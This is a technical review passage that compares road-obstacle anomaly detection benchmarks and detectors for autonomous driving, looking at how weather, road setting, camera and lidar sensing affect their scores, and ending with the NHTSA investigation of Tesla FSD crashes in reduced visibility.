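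AVOID's networks learn "obstacle" as one of 17 ordinary classes, from 39 objects in the training and validation images. The test images contain six other objects. AVOID therefore tests whether a network can recognise new examples of a class it was trained on, which is easier than detecting objects that belong to none of its classes.

Even so, the networks did much worse on the test images. For ESANet, which also uses depth, the overlap between predicted and true obstacle areas fell from 87.9% in validation to 48.8% in testing. For BiSeNet, the best of the 23 networks in that comparison, it fell from 64.6% to 51.2%. The new objects may explain only part of the drop, because the test also uses different towns and deliberately difficult routes, and accuracy fell over all classes. The main results average over all 42 conditions, so they do not show the effect of weather. If the 1,134 test images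 were split evenly, each condition would have 27.

*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, includes scenes with unknown objects and scenes with two levels of adverse conditions. Gao and colleagues used 240 of the harder images to test detectors trained on Cityscapes, and the detectors did worse than in real bad weather. Mask2Anomaly, for example, had an FPR95 of 41.2 on MUAD and 3.6 on ACDC-POC.

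Simulated rain is unlikely to be that much harder than real rain. Computer graphics look different from photographs even in clear weather, and MUAD's objects differ from those in ACDC-POC. To measure the effect of weather, a simulated benchmark should include the same objects in clear simulated scenes and use results on those scenes as the baseline, rather than results on real photographs.

*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difference in appearance because it both trains and tests detectors on CARLA scenes. It defines normal as whatever the training drives contain, including the towns, traffic behaviour and weather. These drives include every listed weather condition but none of the 178 unusual objects. AnoVox therefore tests for new objects in familiar weather, although the software lets researchers remove some conditions from the training drives. The listed conditions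 do not include fog, snow or night.

When trained only on normal scenes, RbA had an AUROC of 57.3 on AnoVox, close to chance, and an FPR95 of 100. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that the same software renders both the objects and the scenery, so the objects do not stand out visually the way they might in a composite image. The scoring is also unusually strict because it divides space into half-metre cubes, which makes anomalies rarer than they are among pixels, and includes many frames without a visible anomaly. Scores were higher on the original sensor data.

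*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) reports more success on AnoVox with eight detectors of a kind used mainly to inspect factory products. These detectors learn what normal images look like, without needing class labels or foreign objects. The best two reached pixel APs of 68 and 66 on 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. These figures are not comparable with RbA's, which are calculated over cubes instead of pixels.

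PatchCore, another of the eight, separated frames with anomalies from normal ones almost perfectly (AUROC 99) but located the objects very poorly, with a pixel AP between 2 and 10. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its lack of positional information. With only ten scenes, it may also have relied on some other feature of the frames in which objects appear. Dinomaly, one of the two best, tended to miss tiny or distant objects and produced wrong maps on curved roads. Fog and bends would probably make those failures more common, but the results are not split by weather.

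### Why generated weather looks so mild

In adverse weather, RPL lost 1.5 points of AP on ClimaOoD and 15.8 on ComsAmy, while Mask2Anomaly lost 1.3 and 21.6. Artificial weather can also cause large losses, as the crude smog in the ATTA experiments reduced PEBAL to chance level. The gap between the two benchmarks must therefore come from the way ClimaOoD makes and selects its images, from other differences among ComsAmy's photographs, or from both.

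Image generators may keep objects too visible in fog. A generator prompted for a dog tends to produce a recognisable one. *ClimaOoD* adds the dog after the weather is already in the picture, and nothing in its method makes the dog fade with distance as the fog equation requires. In a scene meant to have 100 m visibility, a dog 50 m away should keep only 22% of its clear-weather contrast. If it keeps 60%, it looks as it would in natural fog with a visibility of about 290 m, however thick the fog looks in the rest of the picture.

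*ACDC* (2021) reports that networks segmented people, riders and bicycles worst in real fog, probably because distant examples had both low contrast and few pixels. Researchers could check whether generated fog has the same effect by comparing detection rates for near and distant objects of the same kind. If a detector finds distant dogs as easily in generated fog as in clear air, the generated fog is not realistic.

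However, visible objects are at most part of the explanation. The objects in ACDC-POC are painted too, yet AP fell by more than 20 points because detectors raised false alarms on ordinary parts of the pictures. Generated backgrounds in *ClimaOoD* caused few extra false alarms, which suggests that the generator's rain, snow and darkness also change roads and buildings too little. The paper's realism test would not reveal this, because its real images came from RoadAnomaly21, which the paper lists as clear. Detector scores on those images correlated well with scores on the generated ones (0.86 and 0.87 for two kinds of score).

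ClimaOoD's backgrounds can be tested without anomalies. A network trained on Cityscapes could segment the known classes in the clear and adverse images, and its drop in accuracy between them could be compared with its drop in real weather. Night would be a useful case because *LiDSeg* (2026) found it the hardest of ACDC's four conditions even for networks trained on ACDC, with a mIoU of only about 55%. If generated night barely affects a network trained on daytime streets, the generated weather is too mild.

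Manual screening may have removed the hardest images, because the researchers kept those with clear annotations and an object that is hard to see is also hard to outline. Suppose 100 foggy images each contain one object, and 40 of those objects are barely visible. A detector misses 30% of the barely visible objects and 5% of the others, or 15% overall. If screening removes 36 of the 40 difficult images, the detector misses only 6.6% of the remaining objects. With a miss rate of 5% in clear weather, screening alone reduces the apparent effect of fog from 10 percentage points to less than 2. Testing the detector on a random sample of the rejected images would show how much screening changes the miss rate. The labels could come from the boxes in which the generator painted the objects, so that objects too faint to outline would still count.

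Differences in objects and places among ComsAmy's photographs may also exaggerate the effect of weather. Results on ACDC-POC give this some support. RPL's FPR95 was only 2.6 on ACDC-POC, which has real fog, rain, snow and darkness, compared with 61 on ComsAmy's photographs of adverse conditions. Part of this gap may arise because ComsAmy used a reduced version of RPL and includes sandstorms and blizzards, but the gap is so large that much of it is probably due to ComsAmy's objects and road settings.

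A better experiment would insert the same object, at the same size and position, into clear-weather and bad-weather photographs of the same street. ACDC has clear-weather photographs of its routes, so most of the material already exists. The objects should fade with distance, and the threshold should stay at its clear-weather value. If AP still fell by 15 points or more, ClimaOoD's weather would be too weak to serve as a test. If it fell by only 1 or 2, most of ComsAmy's gap would have to come from its objects and places.

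## Comparisons between benchmarks from different road settings

A detector trained on German city streets may score a mountain road as anomalous even in sunshine. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, because it comes from running one detector on several benchmarks that were photographed in different places but also differ in their objects and cameras.

### What the standard benchmarks contain

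Most figures in the table below come from Chan and colleagues, who compared earlier datasets with two of their own. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 survey by Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, describes the places shown in LostAndFound. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, gives the sizes of Fishyscapes Static and RoadAnomaly.

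| Benchmark | Test images | Anomaly pixels | Objects | Settings | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 0.12% | 9 kinds | 13 scenes near Stuttgart: housing, car parks, industrial areas | Clear, day |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 275 | 0.23% | 7 kinds | Part of LostAndFound | Clear, day |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 2.1% | 12 kinds, pasted in | Cityscapes streets | Clear, day |
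| RoadAnomaly | 60 | 9.9% | Animals, rocks, cones and others | Web photographs, including villages and mountains | Clear, snow, rain, fog, night |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 13.8% | 26 kinds | 100 different places worldwide | Clear, snow |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 0.12% | 31 kinds | 8 scenes in Germany and Switzerland | Clear, snow, night |
| CAOS BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 0.83% | Bicycles, motorcycles, trains | American roads | Clear, snow, rain, night |

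Published descriptions of the weather and lighting in RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 conflict. Xia and colleagues list RoadAnomaly as a clear-weather benchmark, and Laskar and colleagues list it as daytime. But Gao, Yan and He describe snow, rain, fog and night scenes in it and print examples, so the table uses their description. Bogdoll and colleagues' survey classifies all of RoadAnomaly21 as clear, but Chan and colleagues, who created it, also list snow. They don't list rain, fog or night, although RoadAnomaly21 extends RoadAnomaly. This may be because 68 of its 100 images are new and they removed low-quality images.

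The survey mentions night and snow only for a small extra set of RoadObstacle21 images, but Chan and colleagues list both conditions for the main set too. They also describe a further 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms. They left these out of their experiments because they differed too much from the training data, so the benchmark's published comparisons omit the images that would best test severe weather.

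BDD-Anomaly has the most varied weather of the larger sets, but its three "anomaly" classes are all Cityscapes classes. A detector trained on Cityscapes should not flag a bicycle, for example, so researchers can use this benchmark only with networks trained without those three classes.

### One detector on several benchmarks

The next table gives FPR95 in percent for detectors trained mainly on Cityscapes. Gao, Yan and He report the PEBAL results, *SAFe* reports its own, and the rest come from Mu and colleagues. The table omits AP because object sizes differ between the benchmarks.

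| Detector | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 1.5 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 12.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.8 | 4.4 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| RbA | – | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 0.5 |
| UNO | 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| PixOOD | – | 0.5 | 4.3 | 54.3 | 0.3 |
| LARAD | 0.04 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| SAFe | 0.004 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.04 |

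PEBAL's false positive rate is about 30 times higher on RoadAnomaly than on Fishyscapes Static. Both Fishyscapes sets use the same camera setup as Cityscapes (Blum, 2019, *Fishyscapes*), so the 3-point rise from Static to LostAndFound comes mainly from replacing pasted objects with real ones, most of them small. The rate rises another 40 points from LostAndFound to RoadAnomaly, where the places, cameras, weather and objects all change at once.

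Newer detectors have much smaller performance gaps between benchmarks. RbA does almost equally well on LostAndFound and RoadAnomaly, while LARAD and SAFe do worse on LostAndFound. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD is less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles because it relies on the layout of the scene. Judged by these two benchmarks alone, small objects are now a bigger problem than unfamiliar places.

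The gap has not closed completely, though. LARAD's FPR95 is 0.04% on Static and 3.96% on RoadAnomaly, or about 800 and 83,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a Cityscapes-sized frame. RoadAnomaly's labels are public, and both LARAD and SAFe used the benchmark to compare versions of their designs, so their scores on it may overstate their performance. However, LARAD also does well on RoadAnomaly21, whose labels Chan and colleagues withhold.

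### Did better pretraining close the gap?

Stronger underlying networks explain much of the improvement. Gao, Yan and He tested the plain energy score, which uses no foreign objects in training, with two networks trained on Cityscapes. On RoadAnomaly, switching from DeepLabv3+ to Segmenter, a transformer, lowered FPR95 from 70.2 to 19.8 and raised AP from 19.5 to 75.6. The formula was the same, so the gain came from the network. It can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the two networks also differ in architecture and normalisation.

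*SAFe* comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. It compares two copies of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, one pretrained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs and the other pretrained with DINOv3, which learns from large image collections without labels. A small added model then learned which image features are typical of Cityscapes. With DINOv3, FPR95 fell from 17.7 to 7.8 and AP rose from 51.9 to 68.7. These are averages over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes sets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from unfamiliar places.

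The full SAFe detector combines features from two frozen DINOv3 networks, a transformer and a ConvNeXt. It estimates how probable each feature vector is among the 19 known classes and gives improbable vectors high anomaly scores. A segmentation program, SAM3, then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each one. Finally, SAFe gives the lowest score in the image to everything SAM3 identifies as "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky".

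This last step helps in unfamiliar scenery. When *SAFe* applied it to PixOOD on RoadAnomaly, FPR95 fell from 25.1 to 14.9, which suggests that many of PixOOD's false alarms were on ordinary background. But on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the same step raised SAFe's own FPR95 from 6.7 to 11.0. If SAM3's outline of the road includes a small box, the step gives the box the lowest score too.

The table below gives the best results in the two papers, dated July and September 2026. It leaves out PixOOD because PixOOD's published results were probably not all computed on the same pixels.

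| Benchmark | Highest AP | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 99.6 (SAFe) | 0.004 (SAFe) |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 89.1 (UNO with SAM3) | 1.1 (UNO with SAM3) |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.1 (LARAD) | 4.0 (LARAD) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.6 (LARAD) | 2.0 (UNO) |
| RoadObstacle21 | 95.5 (SAFe) | 0.04 (SAFe) |

The gap remains larger for a March 2026 detector by He and colleagues, which builds on Mask2Anomaly and has an FPR95 of 12.9 on RoadAnomaly, compared with 2.3 on Fishyscapes Static.

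### Scenery that the scores leave out

PixOOD's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly is 4.3 in Mu and colleagues' table but 27.9 in *SAFe*, probably because one result counts only road pixels and the other counts the whole scene. The earlier test by de Martino and colleagues on LostAndFound showed how much this choice matters. It also fits this explanation that PixOOD's FPR95 is 0.3 on RoadObstacle21, which scores only the road, and 54.3 on RoadAnomaly21, which scores most of the scene. PixOOD's apparent success in unfamiliar places may therefore be limited to the road surface.

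RoadAnomaly21 also leaves some scenery out of scoring. Its void regions include background mountains and water, as well as areas that are hard to label because they look so unlike Cityscapes. Mu and colleagues show failures in which LARAD flags a carriage and distant mountains, and explain that neither the texture nor the layout of these appeared in training. RoadAnomaly21 would not penalise the false alarm on the mountains, so low scores there understate how often unfamiliar scenery causes false alarms.

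A false alarm on a distant mountain matters less for a vehicle than one on the road. But to discount false alarms off the road, the software must locate the road, which can also be harder in an unfamiliar setting.

### What looks strange outside the city

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020), in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, examined what a Cityscapes-trained detector flags on highways and in the countryside. They used about 2,100 A2D2 images, choosing 2,000 at random and the rest because they contained tractors. A2D2 is also German, so the road setting and camera change but the country does not.

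Their method evaluates whole segments. It calculates 75 measures for each segment that the segmentation network predicts, such as the average entropy inside the segment and along its edge. A small second network, trained only on Cityscapes, uses these measures to estimate how well the segment overlaps the true object. The method flags a segment if the estimated overlap is below 50%.

The detector flagged 0.06 segments per image on Cityscapes and 0.82 on A2D2, about 14 times as many. It found 77% of the large tractors, which are a new kind of object for the network. But tractors made up only 1.3% of the flagged segments that Oberdiek and colleagues later sorted by type. Most of the others were highway fences, forest and grassland, large trucks, and tunnels or bridges over the road.

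Oberdiek and colleagues treat these results as successes because they wanted to find scenes worth adding to the training data. For an obstacle detector, most of these flags would be false alarms, because trucks, vegetation and fences are all Cityscapes classes, and a highway fence is a new example of a known class. The network also often segmented these places poorly, so the flags were useful warnings about the network, but they did not mark obstacles.

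Several features of a road setting can cause such errors, most directly the road surface. Gao, Yan and He note that Cityscapes has well-paved roads of fairly uniform colour, while the village and mountain roads in RoadAnomaly vary with the material, wear, soil and vegetation. Earlier detectors often mistook these variations for anomalies.

Unclear road edges are another problem. In a European city, a kerb or a painted line usually separates the road from its surroundings. Laskar and colleagues found the boundaries of Indian roads so unclear that they labelled the drivable ground beside the road as road. A detector that relies on clear edges may give high anomaly scores to a gravel shoulder, or treat an obstacle on the shoulder as roadside clutter. LARAD may be especially prone to the second error, because it is trained to treat the same object as normal beside the road and anomalous on it.

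Oberdiek and colleagues found that vegetation can cause false alarms when it fills much more of the picture than it does in a city. Clutter makes obstacles harder to pick out. Most standard benchmarks place an obstacle on an almost empty road, which helps it stand out, but beside an Indian street the same object may be among shop goods, parked vehicles and pedestrians.

On a highway, the main difficulty is distance, because a vehicle must detect an obstacle while it is still farther away than the vehicle's stopping distance. The values in the table are calculated for a reaction time of one second, braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road, and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The last column gives the apparent width of a half-metre-wide object at the stopping distance.

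| Speed | Stopping distance | Width in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 36 pixels |
| 90 km/h | 70 m | 14 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 129 m | 8 pixels |

The half-metre object covers about a twentieth as many pixels at highway speed as at city speed. Laskar and colleagues measured how well detectors find whole objects of different sizes, using the F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 100. One detector, RbA, scored 71 on large objects, 33 on small ones and 12 on the smallest group, which are about 7 to 16 pixels wide. The half-metre object would be in the small group at 50 km/h and in the smallest group at the two higher speeds. A highway benchmark that shows obstacles only at city distances would not measure this drop in detection.

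### The same Indian roads with two training sets

The 2025 ISSU dataset, by Laskar and colleagues, tests the effect of unfamiliar surroundings much better than a comparison between benchmarks does. It has 3,436 training images and 980 test images from Indian roads, with labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes. The test images also contain anomalies on the road or within two metres of it, such as tyres, animals, water tanks, piles of sand and deep potholes. Because ISSU has its own training set, researchers can train a detector on either Indian or German streets and test both versions on the same images, which keeps the objects, their sizes, the weather and the test camera the same.

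Each entry in the table gives the result in percent after training on Indian roads, then after training on Cityscapes. Most figures come from Laskar and colleagues. *SAFe* adds its own results and those missing from their tables.

| Detector | Whole scene: AP | Whole scene: FPR95 | Road only: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 64.5 → 48.3 | 4.4 → 64.9 | 1.9 → 40.8 |
| RbA | 79.1 → 56.4 | 3.9 → 80.7 | 1.7 → 68.9 |
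| UNO | 71.4 → 55.5 | 3.0 → 92.9 | 1.2 → 90.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 32.0 → 37.5 | 66.9 → 79.8 | 78.5 → 45.8 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 → 11.4 | 39.4 → 73.7 | 4.3 → 5.1 |
| SAFe | 58.8 → 32.1 | 17.7 → 16.9 | 1.5 → 1.7 |

RbA and UNO do very well on Indian streets after training on similar roads, so these streets are not too difficult in themselves. But after training on Cityscapes, the same detectors have to flag most of the normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels. Cityscapes-trained UNO has an FPR95 of only 2.0 on RoadAnomaly21, so good results on that benchmark's varied photographs evidently don't guarantee good results in an unfamiliar country.

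FPR95 exaggerates the failure. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal pixels, RbA trained on Cityscapes still catches 79% of anomaly pixels, compared with 96% after training on Indian roads. Some of the remaining fifth score so low that catching enough of them to reach 95% would mean flagging nearly every pixel. So the unfamiliar setting causes misses as well as the false alarms on strange-looking roads that earlier tests emphasised.

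Some of these misses may come from differences in labelling. ISSU counts barricades and short poles in the road as anomalies, but Cityscapes has classes for fences and poles. A network trained on Cityscapes that confidently labels a barricade as a fence will give it a low anomaly score. Training on ISSU's labels should make this mistake less likely, which would widen the apparent gap between the two training sets.

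PixOOD and SAFe lose hardly any performance on the road surface. Both use frozen features from networks pretrained on large image collections, which probably help them recognise a wide range of asphalt and dirt as road. Laskar and colleagues also suggest that roads are more uniform than the rest of a scene. Across the whole scene, though, both detectors lose AP. SAFe's AP falls by 27 points, almost half its value, although its FPR95 stays the same. The share of anomaly pixels is identical in the two tests, so SAFe's AP must fall because more of its highest-scoring pixels are ordinary ones. Better pretraining has therefore removed most of the performance loss on the road in this test, but not in the rest of the scene.

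Mask2Anomaly is an exception, since training on Indian roads made some of its results worse. It also did badly on the whole scene with either training set, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of road setting.

Changing the camera can worsen anomaly detection as much as changing the country. ISSU has a second test set of 1,140 labelled frames, also recorded in India but with a consumer dashcam. On this set, whole-scene FPR95 for detectors trained on Indian roads rose from 3.9 to 29.4 for RbA and from 3.0 to 89.7 for UNO. Laskar and colleagues attribute these increases to the camera's lower quality, although the clips also show different scenes and objects. For SAFe, FPR95 rose only from 17.7 to 19.0.

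### Low light compared with an unfamiliar place

Laskar and colleagues also split the test images into clear daytime scenes and a "low light" group that combines night, rain, fog and dawn. The table gives results on the 980-image test set for detectors trained on Indian roads.

| Detector | AP: day | low light | FPR95: day | low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 65.4 | 58.9 | 3.7 | 16.9 |
| RbA | 79.6 | 75.4 | 3.4 | 74.4 |
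| Mask2Anomaly | 35.1 | 20.0 | 61.0 | 91.4 |
| PixOOD | 34.2 | 5.6 | 32.5 | 60.6 |

PEBAL lost 6 points of AP in low light and 16 when trained on data from the wrong country, and RbA lost 4 and 23 points respectively. PixOOD instead lost more in low light (29 points) than from the change of training set (9 points). Whether weather or place matters more therefore depends on the detector, and a benchmark that varied only one of them would rank these three misleadingly.

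The two kinds of loss are not strictly comparable. The test images stay the same when the training set changes, but the daytime and low-light groups contain different objects, so differences in object size could account for part of the change in AP. The training images also include some low-light scenes, so a detector trained only in clear weather might lose more. Because the low-light group combines four conditions, its results can't be used to separate the effect of fog from that of darkness.

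### Unpaved, forest, desert and snow-covered roads

There is little direct evidence on the road settings least like Cityscapes. RoadAnomaly includes village and mountain roads, but it has only 60 images and researchers report one score for all of them. Researchers also report a single score for RoadAnomaly21, which includes some snow. ComsAmy covers seven road settings but has no separate results for each. ClimaOoD found large differences between road settings, but its scenes are generated and include no forest, desert or unpaved road.

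Oberdiek and colleagues show that forests beside a road can trigger false alarms, but this is not a test on a forest track. ISSU covers rough and poorly marked roads, but mostly in and around towns. The changes in colour, texture and edges described above make it plausible that detectors will do badly on a desert road or under deep snow. However, the evidence consists of example pictures and results from milder changes of scenery, which don't give a reliable estimate of how much performance would drop.

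Comparing existing benchmarks would not isolate the effect of road setting, because they also differ in other ways. RoadAnomaly's photographs often show large animals, and some were taken from beside the road or with a deliberately blurred background. LostAndFound shows small boxes and toys from a camera mounted in a car. If a detector does worse on RoadAnomaly, the cause could be the mountain road, the animal, the viewpoint or the blur.

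RoadObstacle21 comes closer to a fair comparison because one team placed similar obstacles on different road surfaces and scored detectors only on the road. In their survey, Bogdoll and colleagues count seven road types in the dataset, but Chan and colleagues count only eight scenes, so nearly every road type is represented by a single place. If a detector failed on the gravel road, nobody could tell whether the gravel or something else about that road caused the failure. The 327 images therefore amount to about eight independent samples of road.

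## Recorded drives and crash records

A recorded drive captures real obstacles in real weather through the vehicle's own sensors. The newest recordings also include lidar data. Lidar measures distances directly, and bad weather affects it differently than it affects cameras.

A lidar sends out laser pulses in a full circle and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points. A pulse that returns after a third of a microsecond has travelled 100 m, so it hit something 50 m away. Darkness hardly matters, because the lidar supplies its own light, but fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If fog affects the laser as much as visible light, a return keeps a share exp(−2βd) of its clear-air strength. At 100 m visibility, that is about 5% for an object 50 m away, and a return that is too weak produces no point. Raindrops, fog droplets and snowflakes can also reflect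 pulses, which adds false points in empty air. A wet road acts partly as a mirror and sends much of the light away from the sensor, so patches of road can vanish from the cloud. The rainy recordings in *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) have visibly fewer points from the road surface.

Losing lidar points matters most for small or distant objects. The lidar in *DriveOSS* has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically. If the spacing is even, neighbouring beams are 12 cm apart at 20 m and 31 cm apart at 50 m. Only one or two rows of points then fall on a half-metre-tall box 50 m away, so rain that removes a few of those points could remove most of the evidence of the box.

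### Real obstacles in five conditions

DriveOSS contains 12,661 lidar frames from 52 drives, with matching pictures from six cameras. The drives took place in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions, but not in fog. Locations include city centres, rural roads, car parks and industrial areas.

Unknown objects, including cardboard boxes, ladders, shopping carts, backpacks and fallen signs, appear in 33 of the drives. Yan and colleagues placed some of them on or beside the road and came across others during ordinary driving. An object counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of 19 known classes and lies on the drivable surface or right next to it. The known classes follow SemanticKITTI, a widely used lidar dataset, rather than Cityscapes. Scoring excludes permanent fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters.

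The tested networks were trained without unknown objects, using nine anomaly-free DriveOSS drives, SemanticKITTI and Panoptic-CUDAL, a dataset recorded in rain in rural Australia. The nine drives cover all five conditions, so DriveOSS, like AnoVox, tests for new objects in kinds of weather already in the training data. A network trained only on clear-weather data might do worse.

One of the detectors, LIDO, calculates its own anomaly score from the features it learns for each point. For the other networks, Yan and colleagues used five scores developed for images: maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy, entropy and RbA. The table gives some results on the test drives, in percent.

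| Network and score | Sensors | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | Lidar | 91.70 | 32.66 | 4.44 |
| P3Former, RbA | Lidar | 89.80 | 45.94 | 3.53 |
| LCPS, entropy | Lidar | 79.76 | 46.95 | 1.38 |
| LCPS, entropy | Lidar and camera | 78.67 | 54.44 | 1.59 |
| Mask4Former3D, maximum softmax | Lidar | 79.43 | 98.74 | 10.27 |
| Mask4Former3D, maximum softmax | Lidar and camera | 70.38 | 96.85 | 7.11 |
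| Mask4Former3D, RbA | Lidar | 67.91 | 100.00 | 12.57 |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | Lidar and camera | 45.43 | 100.00 | 5.79 |

LIDO has the best AUROC and FPR95 of all the combinations tested. Mask4Former3D with the RbA score has the highest AP but the worst possible FPR95, 100. Both results are possible because a detector can reach an AP of this size by giving only a few anomaly points very high scores. If it ranked one anomaly point in eight above all ordinary points and scattered the rest at random, its AP would be about 13. As in the smog tests, an FPR95 of 100 also implies that the detector missed some anomalies, perhaps because the network confidently assigned some whole objects to a known class. On a separate set of validation drives, this combination again had the highest AP (9.75) and an FPR95 of 100.

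Even LIDO is far from usable when set to catch 95% of the anomaly points, because it would also flag a third of the ordinary ones. Anomalies make up roughly 0.3% of the scored points, as estimated from the results of detectors that flagged nearly everything, so fewer than one in a hundred of LIDO's flagged points would belong to an unknown object.

Yan and colleagues also set each detector's threshold on the validation drives and kept it for the test. When they counted flagged points as unknown, LIDO's mIoU on known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, because many correctly recognised points became false alarms.

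### Adding a camera

A camera captures colour and texture that lidar does not, so combining the two might help. Yan and colleagues tested this with two networks, each in a lidar-only version and a version that also received the front camera's image. The table shows their mIoU on known classes, in percent. The drives with anomalies followed different routes from the drives without them.

| Network | Sensors | Anomaly-free drives | Validation drives with anomalies | Test drives with anomalies |
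|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPS | Lidar | 51.9 | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| LCPS | Lidar and camera | 54.1 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Mask4Former3D | Lidar | 35.0 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| Mask4Former3D | Lidar and camera | 48.4 | 31.6 | 28.5 |

The camera helped both networks on the anomaly-free drives and raised Mask4Former3D's mIoU by more than 13 points. On the other routes it helped in only one case, by a quarter of a point, and it lowered Mask4Former3D's mIoU on the validation drives by 14 points.

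The camera's effect on anomaly detection depended on the network. Adding it to Mask4Former3D lowered AUROC and AP on the test drives for all five scores, with AUROC falling by 9 to 24 points. With LCPS, the camera raised AP slightly for every score and improved the weakest scores considerably, but the best FPR95 rose from 47 to 54 and the best AUROC fell by a point. On the validation drives, the camera raised LCPS's AUROC for all five scores.

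Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make a network more sensitive to changed conditions. This is plausible, since darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar. If it is the main reason, the losses should be concentrated at night and in bad weather, but the published results don't separate the conditions. The test design may also have contributed to the losses, because the lidar points covered a full circle while the networks received only the forward camera view, so they had no images of most of the surroundings.

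### One score for five conditions

Yan and colleagues report how many frames and anomaly points each condition contributes, but they do not report anomaly scores by condition in the paper or its supplement. The counts show that the overall score depends little on some conditions. The table covers the test drives, and its last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Condition | Drives | Frames | Anomaly points | Share of anomaly points | Anomaly points per frame |
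|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 1,766 | 885,729 | 76.6% | 502 |
| Cloudy | 2 | 666 | 71,440 | 6.2% | 107 |
| Rain | 2 | 618 | 66,509 | 5.8% | 108 |
| Snow | 2 | 352 | 89,803 | 7.8% | 255 |
| Night | 2 | 357 | 42,979 | 3.7% | 120 |

Clear weather accounts for 47% of the frames but 77% of the anomaly points. Night accounts for less than 4% of the anomaly points, so a detector could miss all of those and still catch 96% of the total. Because FPR95 is measured at a 95% detection rate, the detector's score could still be excellent.

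False alarms can be just as uneven. Night accounts for 9.5% of the frames. If all frames have about the same number of ordinary points, LIDO's FPR95 of 32.66 could mean that it flags about a third of those points in every condition, or that it flags all of them at night and about 26% the rest of the time.

Publishing AP separately for each condition would not fully solve the problem, because the objects also differ between conditions. Clear frames have almost five times as many anomaly points as rainy ones. Weather is unlikely to be the main reason, since cloudy frames have as few anomaly points as rainy ones, and clouds do not block a lidar on the road. The objects in the clear drives were probably larger or closer, which would raise AP there.

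The samples of adverse conditions are also small. At ten frames per second, the night and snow parts of the test each amount to about 35 seconds of driving, and the rainy part to about a minute. Each part comes from two drives, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If a detector did badly in snow, the cause could easily be one unusual street or one difficult object.

### STU and other recorded datasets

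*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced STU, the main recorded lidar benchmark for anomalies before DriveOSS. It has 70 drives for validation and testing and two anomaly-free drives for training, all recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Some of its anomalies appeared on public roads. According to Huang and colleagues, the researchers placed others, such as a computer monitor, in a controlled area and drove past them slowly. STU covers urban and rural roads, but Yan and colleagues list it as limited to clear daytime conditions.

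Detectors still perform poorly on STU. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists baseline results on STU's validation drives. A deep ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, had an AUROC of 90.9, an FPR95 of 37.3 and an AP of 6.9. MC dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, did worse, at 65.8, 79.8 and 0.2.

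The ensemble's results on STU, which has no rain, snow or darkness, resemble LIDO's on DriveOSS. This suggests that bad weather is not needed to explain the low scores on DriveOSS. The comparison can't rule out an effect of weather on lidar detectors, because the networks, objects and places also differ.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* concludes that lidar detectors lag well behind image detectors. The rarity of anomaly points explains only part of the gap. SAFe, which was pretrained on photographs, has an AP of 95.5 on RoadObstacle21, where anomalies are about as rare as in DriveOSS. The lidar detectors have no comparable pretraining.

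Yan and colleagues compare 19 driving datasets, of which only three label anomalies in lidar data: STU, DriveOSS and a benchmark published with LIDO. The LIDO benchmark inserts computer-generated objects into real clear-weather scans. SemanticSTF, another of the 19, has real fog, rain and snow but no labelled anomalies. Researchers still rely on clear-weather tests. For example, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) evaluates its method on STU and on SemanticKITTI, where two leftover categories of known objects stand in for unknown ones.

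Among the camera datasets, ISSU divides conditions only into daytime and a mixed low-light group, so none of the recorded datasets described here shows how a detector's anomaly score changes in fog alone or snow alone.

### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

Crash records cover the whole system, including its planning software and any human driver. The most relevant official investigation is into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility.

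In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The trade publication Just Auto reported that the agency was also examining whether six more were related.

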